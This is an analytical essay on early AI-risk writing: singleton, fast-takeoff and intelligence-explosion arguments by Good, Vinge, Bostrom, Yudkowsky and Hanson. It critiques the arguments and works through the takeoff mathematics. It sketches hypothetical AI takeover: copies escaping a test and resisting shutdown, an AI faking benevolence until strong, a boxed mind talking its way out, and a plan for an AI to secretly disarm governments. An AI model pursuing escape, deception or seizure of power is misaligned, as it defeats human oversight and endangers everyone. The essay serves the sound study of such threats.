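# Singleton and fast-takeoff assumptions in the founding texts of AI risk

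## The argument in outline, its authors and its terms

Between about 1998 and 2014, a small group of writers developed an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control over the future. Most worked at or with the Singularity Institute in the United States or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. In the argument's best-known form, the danger comes from a single AI system that improves very quickly, surpasses every rival and then uses its power for ends its makers did not intend.

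The argument runs in five steps:

1. Engineers build an AI that can do AI research about as well as they can. From then on, AI can improve AI.
2. Improvement becomes fast, because each better system is also a better researcher.
3. One project pulls away from all the others.
4. That project's system becomes able to dominate the world.
5. The system's goals are not ours, so people lose control of the future and perhaps their lives.

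Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) summarize most of this argument in a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They note that each advance makes the next one easier to find, but that the easiest advances come first, so returns may diminish. They still expect rapid improvement. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the right program at high speed by the time someone writes it. They also think human intelligence is unlikely to be the upper limit, and call humans the first and "possibly dumbest" species able to produce a technological civilization. A system with humanlike research ability might therefore reach superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level) before anyone had adequate safety measures ready.

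In discussing goals, they dismiss the robot rebellion of science fiction. People need scarce resources to survive, and an AI may have other uses for them. A system that could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy could make the planet unlivable without malice. They add that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so good early behavior is rather weak evidence of safety.

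They barely argue for the claim that a single project would get far ahead of the others. They compare humans to the first RNA molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but mattered because it came first, and they suggest that the first self-improving AIs may have a similarly large impact for similar reasons. They also warn of an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. But an arms race involves several competitors, and fast improvement could in principle advance many of them together. Getting from fast progress to one dominant system requires a further claim, called locality, that one project or system, rather than the wider economy, contains the self-improvement loop and keeps its gains. Yudkowsky later devoted a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to local versus distributed explosions.

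Three more terms recur in this literature. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and that agency could be a machine, a government or even a shared code.

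A chain of this kind holds only if every step does, so five steps at 70 percent each would give it a probability of about 17 percent. In a 2012 discussion under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled that colleagues had made a similar calculation. They had estimated the probability that AI is possible this century, that a fast takeoff follows if so, and that doom follows a fast takeoff. The researcher recalled individual estimates between 20 and 80 percent and a product of around 10 to 20 percent, but could not find the original numbers, so these figures deserve little weight as forecasts. The researcher also said that the Oxford institute was less concerned than the Singularity Institute and did not accept that AI "inevitably" takes off and takes over.

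Multiplying the probabilities of the steps requires care because the steps depend on each other. A rival six months behind has no time to catch up if improvement takes days, but has plenty if it takes decades, so doubt about speed applies to every later step too. The product is also the probability of only this route to catastrophe, and other routes may need fewer steps.

### Two forerunners

The idea of an AI that builds better AI is older than either institute. Samuel Butler worried in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over people, and a 1935 story by John W. Campbell has a machine that designs better machines and improves faster and faster. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, lists Alan Turing's 1951 warning that thinking machines might soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, and I. J. Good's 1959 account of runaway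 machine improvement. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, named the process the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

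Good's essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He famously wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit the condition, and the version that Gizmodo printed stops just before it.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) restored the condition and complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing consequences. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought change might run beyond control almost as soon as it arrived. He doubted that anyone could confine such a mind, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by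 masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, some piece of "helpful advice" would get the prisoner out. He also thought a ban would not help, because the competitive advantage of automation is so great that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

Vinge describes a fast takeoff and a loss of human control, but he does not assume a single winner. He lists four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent on their own, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. The network route has no leading project.

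He also mentions dangers from people. He repeats a quip by Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. He also reports a reviewer's worry that amplifying the intelligence of individual people creates "a rather sinister elite." These are passing remarks in a paper about something else, but they show that the idea of people using such power against other people was present from the start.

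### The institutes and their people

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no formal education after high school and came to the subject through science fiction and an internet mailing list for technological futurists. For years the institute mostly supported his research. Its stated approach was "Friendly AI," meaning AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it rewrites itself.

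The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on January 30, 2013, but kept its doctrine. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced that its mission stayed the same. It narrowed its activities to research, having handed its rationality training to a separate organization.

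The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, born in 1973, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. By its own account, the institute closed on April 16, 2024. The university's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's early staff, three salaried researchers besides the director, spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI was not yet the main focus. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. AI safety became a core research topic around 2011, and AI governance got its own program only in 2017.

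Three other names come up often. Robin Hanson, born in 1959, is an economist at George Mason University who earlier worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA. He was a research associate of the Oxford institute and the most persistent critic of the fast takeoff within this group. Carl Shulman co-wrote papers with people at both institutes, several of them on arms races and competition between AI projects. Anna Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute. Besides the 2010 paper, she wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* with Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011.

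The argument came from a very small circle. Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute before he had his own institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the Oxford institute helped start in 2006 and that later became Hanson's, and he spoke at the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008. Agreement between the two institutes therefore provides little independent confirmation. Hanson's dissent is valuable partly because he knew the argument as well as its proponents did and still rejected the central claim about speed.

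The main texts, in order:

- 1965: Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the source of the phrase "intelligence explosion."
- 1993: Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which made the runaway a matter of decades and expected nobody to control it.
- 1998: Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an estimate of when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI.
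- 2001: Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a long treatment of how a self-improving system could keep benevolent goals.
- 2002: Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, a catalog of ways to lose humanity's future, with AI as one of many.
- 2005: Bostrom's *What Is a Singleton?*, a short paper on the concept.
- 2008: Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, for years the standard overview of the danger.
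- 2008: the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, about whether takeoff would be fast and local.
- 2009: Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, on competition between AI developers and how to restrain it.
- 2010: the Singularity Institute's short summary by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues.
- 2013: Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on how fast intelligence grows when a mind reinvests it in becoming more intelligent.
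- 2013: *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a model in which a winner-takes-all race favors haste over caution.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which gathered the earlier work into one book. Brundage (2015), reviewing it, found it clearly more rigorous and comprehensive than what had come before.

### One system, three dangers

Suppose a company builds a system that can break into almost any computer network, run as thousands of copies and plan over months. What goes wrong depends on whom the system obeys and what that person wants.

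In one version, the AI obeys nobody. Training has given it a goal that the company did not choose, and more computers would help it achieve that goal. Copies of the AI escape during a test, spread through other firms' data centers and take over payment systems and power grids. The engineers try to shut them down but fail. This is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people who built and used them.

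Misuse occurs when people use obedient AI to cause great harm. For example, a terrorist group could steal a copy of the system and order it to disable the water supply and hospitals of a large country. The system would comply, and many people would die. The group may gain no lasting power from the attack and may not want any.

Instead of a thief, the company's chief executive or the president of the country where it operates could have the system read opponents' mail, empty their accounts and take over the communications of the police and army. Perhaps hardly anyone would die, but afterward no court, election or rival could remove the person in charge. This is called power concentration, in which a person, company or state uses AI to gain control that others cannot check or reverse.

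The categories partly overlap, since a coup is also a harmful use of AI, but they are worth separating because their remedies differ and sometimes conflict. Making the system reliably obedient would prevent the takeover by the machine but would not stop the terrorists or the president, who both depend on its obedience. Restricting the system to a few trusted people makes theft harder, but it also leaves those people with a tool that fewer others have.

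The founding argument is about takeover by misaligned AI, and so was most of the work that followed it. Sandberg writes that the Oxford institute focused mainly on risk from AI systems themselves, "with no human maliciousness"; its influential report on malicious use appeared in 2018, four years after *Superintelligence*. Yet the first four steps of the argument do not settle whose goals the winning system serves, and only the last step makes it about machines against people. If AI improves quickly, one project pulls ahead and its system can dominate the world, then whoever gives that system orders can dominate the world too, provided it obeys.

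That leaves the historical question of how far the belief in a fast takeoff with a single winner made misuse and power concentration secondary concerns, and whether that ranking would hold without that belief. It also leaves the empirical question of whether the belief fits deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which became the dominant way of building AI only as the last of these texts were being finished.

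## The singleton, first proposed as a remedy

Bostrom borrowed the word singleton from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He used it for a world with a single highest authority, which his early writings present largely as a way to prevent disasters. He thought that many independent powers might fight each other or compete until most of what people value was lost, and that a single power above them could prevent this. In these writings, an AI that takes over against everyone's wishes is only one of many kinds of singleton.

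In a November 1998 mailing-list post headed *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was "still looking for a really good definition" of a singleton. He was sure that a singleton need not have a single mind, since it could contain many independent human ones. He tied the concept more to what he called global efficiency. His example of inefficiency came from Hanson, who had described a race to colonize space in which competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. Bostrom considered such a race incompatible with a singleton because it is wasteful for the world as a whole. He left open what a singleton would be efficient at, but its goal might be to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

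Bostrom also mentioned disagreeing with Yudkowsky, who apparently thought that whatever followed the singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence) could take care of itself. Bostrom thought several futures might be possible from that point, and that human choices made beforehand might determine which one happened.

### What counts as a singleton

Seven years later, a short paper, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), gave the agency at the top two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would therefore not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe only if they were too far apart to affect each other.

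Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, and an upload (a human mind copied into a computer) that has enhanced itself to superintelligence and taken over the world. He also counts a moral code, with no ruler, if everyone adopts it and it is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does. Such a code might spread to everyone if it told its followers to favor other followers, because once enough people had adopted it and could check on each other, holdouts would have a selfish reason to join.

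Bostrom also wrote that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and do little more than guarantee security. He warned against picturing it as a huge government bureaucracy.

He wrote that all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Defining the concept this broadly makes it useful for thinking about the long term, but it also makes some claims about singletons true almost by definition. If any arrangement that reliably coordinates the world counts as a singleton, then only a singleton can reliably coordinate the world. Later usage remains broad, and the entry on the term that EA Forum contributor Pablo created requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

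### The problems it was meant to solve

Bostrom listed four problems that a good singleton could solve and that a world of many top-level powers perhaps could not:

- Arms races, which are expensive even when they do not end in war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough.
- A race to colonize space that burns up the resources out there.
- Extreme inequality, including the case in which one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else.
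- Evolution toward a world that contains nothing of value.

The last of these was argued most fully. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) had already set it out in an eleven-step appendix that ends with the singleton, and *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) developed it at length.

The argument begins with copying. Human populations grow slowly because children take years to mature and many people want few of them. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double in days or less. No economy could keep up, and average income would fall toward subsistence. An upload that spent part of its income on music or friendship would have less left for making copies than one that only worked, so over time the uploads that only worked would outnumber the rest. Bostrom imagined one future of endless drudgery and another in which uploads buy arithmetic, language and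 even decision-making from specialized modules, until no conscious mind remains to benefit from what could be an extremely rich society.

He then argued that trying to prevent such competitors from arising would fail, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage. Taxing the outsourcing and subsidizing the worthwhile lives might work. But a country that did this would reduce its own output, and countries that did not would outgrow it, so selection would resume among countries. Only an agency with no outside competitors could sustain the policy indefinitely.

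This is a decent argument, but it depends on the large assumption that evolution would go this way by default. Bostrom himself wrote that there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that. One might also object that a slow-growing country with good defenses could survive while owning a shrinking share of the world. Bostrom considered that case and still called it a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported something worthwhile.

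The argument also doesn't favor a machine as the singleton. Bostrom's 2004 paper lists a stable alliance of leading powers as one possible singleton, so an enforceable treaty would be enough. The argument doesn't require a fast takeoff either, because the danger comes from ordinary competition among many parties. This is nearly the opposite of the later picture, in which one system outruns everyone.

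### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom himself raised the main objection to a singleton. States can turn bad too, but if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilization does, and "all the eggs are in one basket." When a single state fails, he wrote, rivals may overtake or invade it, people may leave, new technology may seep in from abroad, and more successful societies nearby may inspire reformers or revolutionaries. A bad singleton has no neighbors, so none of this would limit the damage. His partial answer was that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself.

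He also thought that creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while others still had significant power, and that trying to prevent one could also do harm.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, pressed the objection much harder. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) appeared as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and which also contained Yudkowsky's overview of AI risk. Caplan had previewed his findings in a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, where the best thing he could say about totalitarian regimes was that the main ones did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China allowed its people relatively normal lives after Mao died. Both changes followed a leader's death, so a regime run by software,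 or by a leader who no longer ages, might not ease in the same way.

In the chapter, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that the estimate involved guesswork. He also argued that people who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks could easily help bring about this greater one, a criticism that applies directly to the singleton as a remedy. *Global catastrophic risks* (2008), a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, highlights a claim from the chapter that complicates the trade-off: totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously.

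Bostrom and Caplan disagree partly because they imagine different governments. Bostrom describes the benefits of a good singleton, while Caplan asks what people are likely to get if they try to build one. Bostrom gives no method for ensuring that a good one comes first, and the tools that would help it keep order, such as surveillance and lie detection, would help a tyrant just as much.

### Singletons in human hands

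Summaries of the founding argument tend to leave out the inequality problem on Bostrom's 2005 list. He described a single state "(or elite group, or an individual)" that obtains superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous resources, a risk now called power concentration. He noted that the person or group might itself become a singleton. His suggested remedy was a singleton created beforehand, which could have shared the benefits more fairly.

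People in control of dangerous technology also featured prominently in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", humanity survives but never reaches its potential. In "shrieks", it reaches only a narrow and undesirable part of that potential. "Whimpers" are slow declines of the kind described above. He ranked eleven bangs roughly by probability, but said he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone shuts down third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

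Three of the shrieks concern domination. In the first, a person's uploaded mind finds ways to make itself smarter, and the smarter version finds more. If this happens suddenly, one upload gets far ahead while everyone else stays near the human level, and the resulting world may reflect the preferences of a single egoist. In the second, a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out the wrong goals. In the third, a repressive government rules the world. A small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals.

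In this last case, as in the usual AI story, the superintelligence must arise suddenly and become powerful enough to take over the world. Bostrom wrote that the result "may reflect only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers." In his account, a fast takeoff with one winner could therefore lead to human tyranny as readily as to a machine out of control, and he gave the shrieks a substantial probability. He was less worried about a crunch in which a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to halt progress forever, since he thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

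His policy recommendations did not specifically address who should control the first superintelligence, despite his earlier point about owners and designers. He recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, and he allowed that a powerful nation or coalition might have to use force to stop the spread of destructive nanotechnology. He also endorsed traditions that help democracies prosper and favored better surveillance. In a footnote, he conceded that dictators could use surveillance and hoped that citizens would be able to monitor those conducting it.

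### Will there be one?

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not.

His first reason was the historical trend toward larger political units. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states, and now they also have multinational organizations and regional alliances. If continued, this trend would lead to a single world order. He added that new technologies might help, that a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could let one agency keep the others from catching up, and that support might grow as coordination problems became more obvious. Catastrophe could speed this up, as when world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he thought cryptography might make centralized control harder, and that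 people might resist a singleton if its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. Counting states is a crude test, since Bostrom had in mind the scope of coordination, and trade and treaties grew over the same period. But none of the new international bodies has the powers in his definition. The United Nations cannot tax the world's people or overrule the great powers, and the European Union could not keep Britain from leaving in 2020.

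The final step may also differ from the earlier ones. Groups have often merged because they faced a common enemy, or because one conquered another while competing with a third. A world government would have no outside enemy to unite against. The earlier mergers made larger competitors, so they are weak evidence of whether the last few competitors would give up their independence. Bostrom could reply, as he did in 2004, that it would be a mistake to judge such a long-term question by current international affairs. That is fair, but it also means that few events in any one century could count against the hypothesis.

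A better argument starts from his remark that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. If singletons never break up, even a small chance of one forming adds up over time. At a constant 1 percent per century, the total passes 50 percent after about 69 centuries. But the chance may not stay constant, because uniting people could become much harder once they have spread to distant star systems. Humanity might also die out first. The argument gives a moderate reason to take the hypothesis seriously over very long periods, but it has almost no bearing on whether the arrival of advanced AI will produce a singleton. That requires a further argument about how a lead becomes dominance.

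The hypothesis also leaves open which kind of singleton would form. Caplan's 5 percent estimate is compatible with Bostrom's "more likely than not" because Caplan was estimating only the chance that a totalitarian singleton would form by a deadline.

### The Sysop and the plan before it

Yudkowsky's early writings, the first of which predates the Singularity Institute, are much more direct about wanting a dominant AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set the goal of creating a mind smarter than any human and strong enough to avert catastrophe and lead the way from there. Yudkowsky most feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which might sterilize the Earth. To create such a mind before that happened, he wanted a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and keeps redesigning itself.

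Much of the plan was surprisingly open. Volunteers around the world would develop the core software, and companies would build an industry on it. But once the AI showed enough promise, the project would continue in secret, on rented computers or its own. The AI would pass quickly through the human level, for reasons the next section examines. With a small laboratory in the basement, it might develop molecular machines in a couple of days. These would spread unnoticed, and the AI would reveal itself only when there were enough "tiny guardians" to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

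Yudkowsky presented this scenario as a success, though anyone else would have described it as one project secretly disarming every government on Earth. In a later note, he called much of the document obsolete, because the new institute no longer planned to work in the open and expected a private research team to design the seed AI. The revision made the project more closed but kept the hope for a powerful guardian.

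Yudkowsky (2001) gave a fuller statement a year later in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He called the first successful friendly AI above the human level the Transition Guide, and he saw no good reason why it should not pursue superintelligence and as much material power as it could get, as fast as possible. People fear power, he argued, because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and an AI need not have that tendency. He acknowledged that his verdict depended entirely on this claim. That is risky, since an AI with no lust for power might still seize it as a means to some other goal.

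He expected the Transition Guide to set up the Sysop Scenario, named after the system operators who run computer networks. One AI would act as an underlying operating system for the solar system and later for all of human space. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house would fail, much as an illegal operation fails on a computer. Everyone alive could choose either to upload and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system or to stay on Earth. This is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since the AI allows no rival and divides up the territory.

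Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop by attacking the alternative of many independent superintelligences. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, most people live as software in thousands of independent communities. Suppose each new superintelligence founded such a community. If attack is easier than defense, the arrangement lasts only until an aggressive AI appears. He compared this to going through a deck of cards, where sooner or later you reach the ace of spades. If each new AI had a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent after a hundred AIs and over 99 percent after five hundred. If defense is easier, someone could create and torture trillions of minds behind defenses that nobody can break.

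The argument is good if attack is easier than defense, because many independent AIs would then create more chances to lose everything than a single Sysop would. It is weaker if defense is easier. If each AI has an even chance of turning out bad, a single Sysop is a coin toss for the entire future, whereas with many well-defended communities about half would be good. Some would be terrible, and how much that matters depends on how one weighs their victims against everyone else. Established AIs might also jointly police the newcomers, which would stop the aggressor without putting one machine in charge, though Bostrom would call that alliance a singleton too.

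Yudkowsky knew the objections that nobody can be trusted with so much power and that relying on a single system is unsafe. He treated them as factual claims for the AI to evaluate. If they were true, a friendly AI would see this and choose many independent civilizations instead. He described the Sysop as only his personal opinion and left the decision to the AI, not its programmers. This avoids imposing his own politics on the future, but it does not really answer the objection about trust. The AI judging whether anyone can be trusted with absolute power is the one that would hold it, and if its goals are slightly wrong, its judgment may be wrong too.

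Yudkowsky gave even less space to unequal human power. Some people worried that only the rich would benefit from the singularity. He replied that this could happen only in a slow singularity without a friendly AI, because a friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own." His answer works only if the takeoff is fast and the AI is friendly to everyone rather than obedient to its owners.

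Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's ranking of bangs, and Bostrom cited an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* twice in *Existential Risks*. The first citation supports his account of a badly programmed superintelligence that wipes out humankind. The second is in the appendix, where a friendly superintelligence is one of his two examples of a singleton that might save humankind.

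## Why the founders expected a fast takeoff

In the plans and warnings described so far, the AI passes through the human level of intelligence too quickly for governments or rival projects to respond. The founders gave several reasons for expecting this, some much better than others.

The founders were often vague about how quickly a takeoff would happen. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) said only that AI comparable to humans would lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) repeated the phrase. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought an AI might improve itself for anywhere from seconds to years before it could be called superintelligent. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff of minutes to days fast, one of months to years moderate,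 and one of decades slow. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book's fourth chapter for an online reading group, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely but could not exclude a slow one.

### The informal reasons

The most important reason is feedback. Human researchers think at about the same speed however good their computers get, but an AI researcher would run on the computers it helps to improve. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's law, the trend for chips to double in capacity every year or two. Suppose human engineers double computing speed every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third four and a half, and speed would become infinite after 36 months.

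Yudkowsky did not believe that figure, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. His point was that a trend produced by people of fixed ability should change once something faster does the work. He had once raised this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed computers a billion times as powerful as a human brain arriving on the old schedule. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the schedule going, but Yudkowsky thought faster engineers ought to beat it.

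In its 2010 summary, the Singularity Institute expected there to be spare hardware, which could add to the effect. Muehlhauser and Salamon called this spare hardware a "computing overhang." But if human-level AI requires the largest computers in existence, there will be little hardware to spare.

An overhang also happens only once, as a participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected. The objection covered both spare hardware and spare "content," the existing books and data from which a young AI could learn quickly. The participant thought both had probably been used up already, and found the chapter's case for a faster takeoff weak.

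Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, also argued that we overestimate the gap in intelligence between ordinary and exceptional people because we mostly compare people with other people. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are close together. An AI that took decades to reach the village idiot's level might therefore pass Einstein's soon afterward. Yudkowsky noted that the mathematician John von Neumann, reputed to be one of the cleverest people who ever lived, did not need a brain even twice the normal size.

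A small difference between two brains may take engineers a long time to close. Chess programs took about thirty years to cross the human range in a single skill, from their first human tournaments in 1967 to their defeat of the world champion in 1997. The founders could correctly reply that those programs did nothing to improve themselves, but then the small gap adds little to the case for a fast takeoff unless the feedback from self-improvement is already strong.

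Finally, the Singularity Institute claimed in its 2010 summary that humans may be the dumbest species able to build a civilization. Evolution works slowly, so the first species to reach the minimum intelligence needed would probably build a civilization long before it became much smarter. I find no comparable reason to think this minimum is also the highest level of intelligence possible.

The physical limits on the speed of thought are far above human speed. Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He estimated that thinking a million times faster is physically possible, which would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds. An AI therefore has room to improve far beyond human level, but it could still take centuries to do so.

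### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom combined these considerations in one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (R) is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence (I). Intelligence therefore grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. As *Superintelligence 6* notes, this equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how O and R change.

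At first, people supply nearly all the optimization power that improves the AI. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI begins to supply most of it. After that, each gain in the AI's intelligence also increases the optimization power going into the next gain.

Three simple cases show how much depends on recalcitrance. In each, intelligence starts at I = 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year (k = 0.1). The AI does all the research on itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence.

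| Recalcitrance as I rises | Growth equation | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | dI/dt = kI | 6.9 years | 23 years | 69 years |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = kI² | 5 years | 9 years | 9.99 years |
| Rises as I² | dI/dt = k/I | 15 years | 495 years | about 5 million years |

The solution in the middle row is I = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite at year 10. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but growth could be enormous first. In the bottom row, I = √(1 + 2kt), and progress keeps slowing. The AI improves itself in all three cases and starts at the same speed, so self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. An explosion depends on whether further improvements get harder, and how quickly.

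Bostrom gave a numerical example in a box in chapter 4. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the key passage in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Bostrom supposes that roughly constant human effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months before the crossover. This implies that each additional unit of capacity takes less effort than the last, so recalcitrance falls as 1/I. In his example, capacity doubles within 7.5 months of the crossover, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

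Bostrom's arithmetic is correct. Here I is the AI's capacity, scaled so that I = 1 at the crossover, where the AI and the people contribute equally. If the AI's contribution is proportional to I, then dI/dt = cI(1 + I), with c = (ln 2)/18 per month. The time from the crossover to any level I is ln(2I/(1 + I))/c, which is 7.5 months for I = 2, 17.97 months for I = 1,000 and 18 months for infinity. By his definitions, this is a moderate takeoff, not a fast one.

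The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stopped falling at the crossover and stayed constant, the first doubling would take 10.5 months, but thousandfold growth would take over 13 years. If it rose in proportion to capacity, the first doubling would take about 15 months and thousandfold growth about 2,100 years. Because the first doubling times are fairly similar, people watching the early months might struggle to tell an explosion from growth that was about to slow.

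Bostrom also gives no scale on which one system is a thousand times as intelligent as another. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls his thin treatment of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with the book's argument. Whether progress is exponential or linear can depend on the scale used. A chess program whose computing power grows exponentially gains rating points at only a steady rate. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A mind that runs a thousand times faster finishes its work sooner, but it might still be unable to solve problems that a better mind could.

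### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or acquire more computing power, which improve its thinking, and then repeat the process with that improved thinking. Returns on cognitive reinvestment are the gains from each round.

He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he denied that AI should behave like uranium. When Enrico Fermi let the reaction sustain itself, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, the same ratio would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

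The speed of a takeoff depends on how much each round of self-improvement adds and how long it takes. An AI that needs a new chip factory for every improvement has to wait years between rounds. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion requires large gains from faster sources, such as rewriting code or renting or stealing time on existing computers.

He described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle," returns shrink so quickly that self-improvement stalls. In an "intelligence combustion," AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion," the first system with large enough returns vastly improves itself before the rest of the world changes much.

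Yudkowsky admitted that the historical evidence was mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in its rating. But chess software also improved a lot. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 running at 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. He concluded that no single law of growth covers every case and looked for evidence about the underlying causes.

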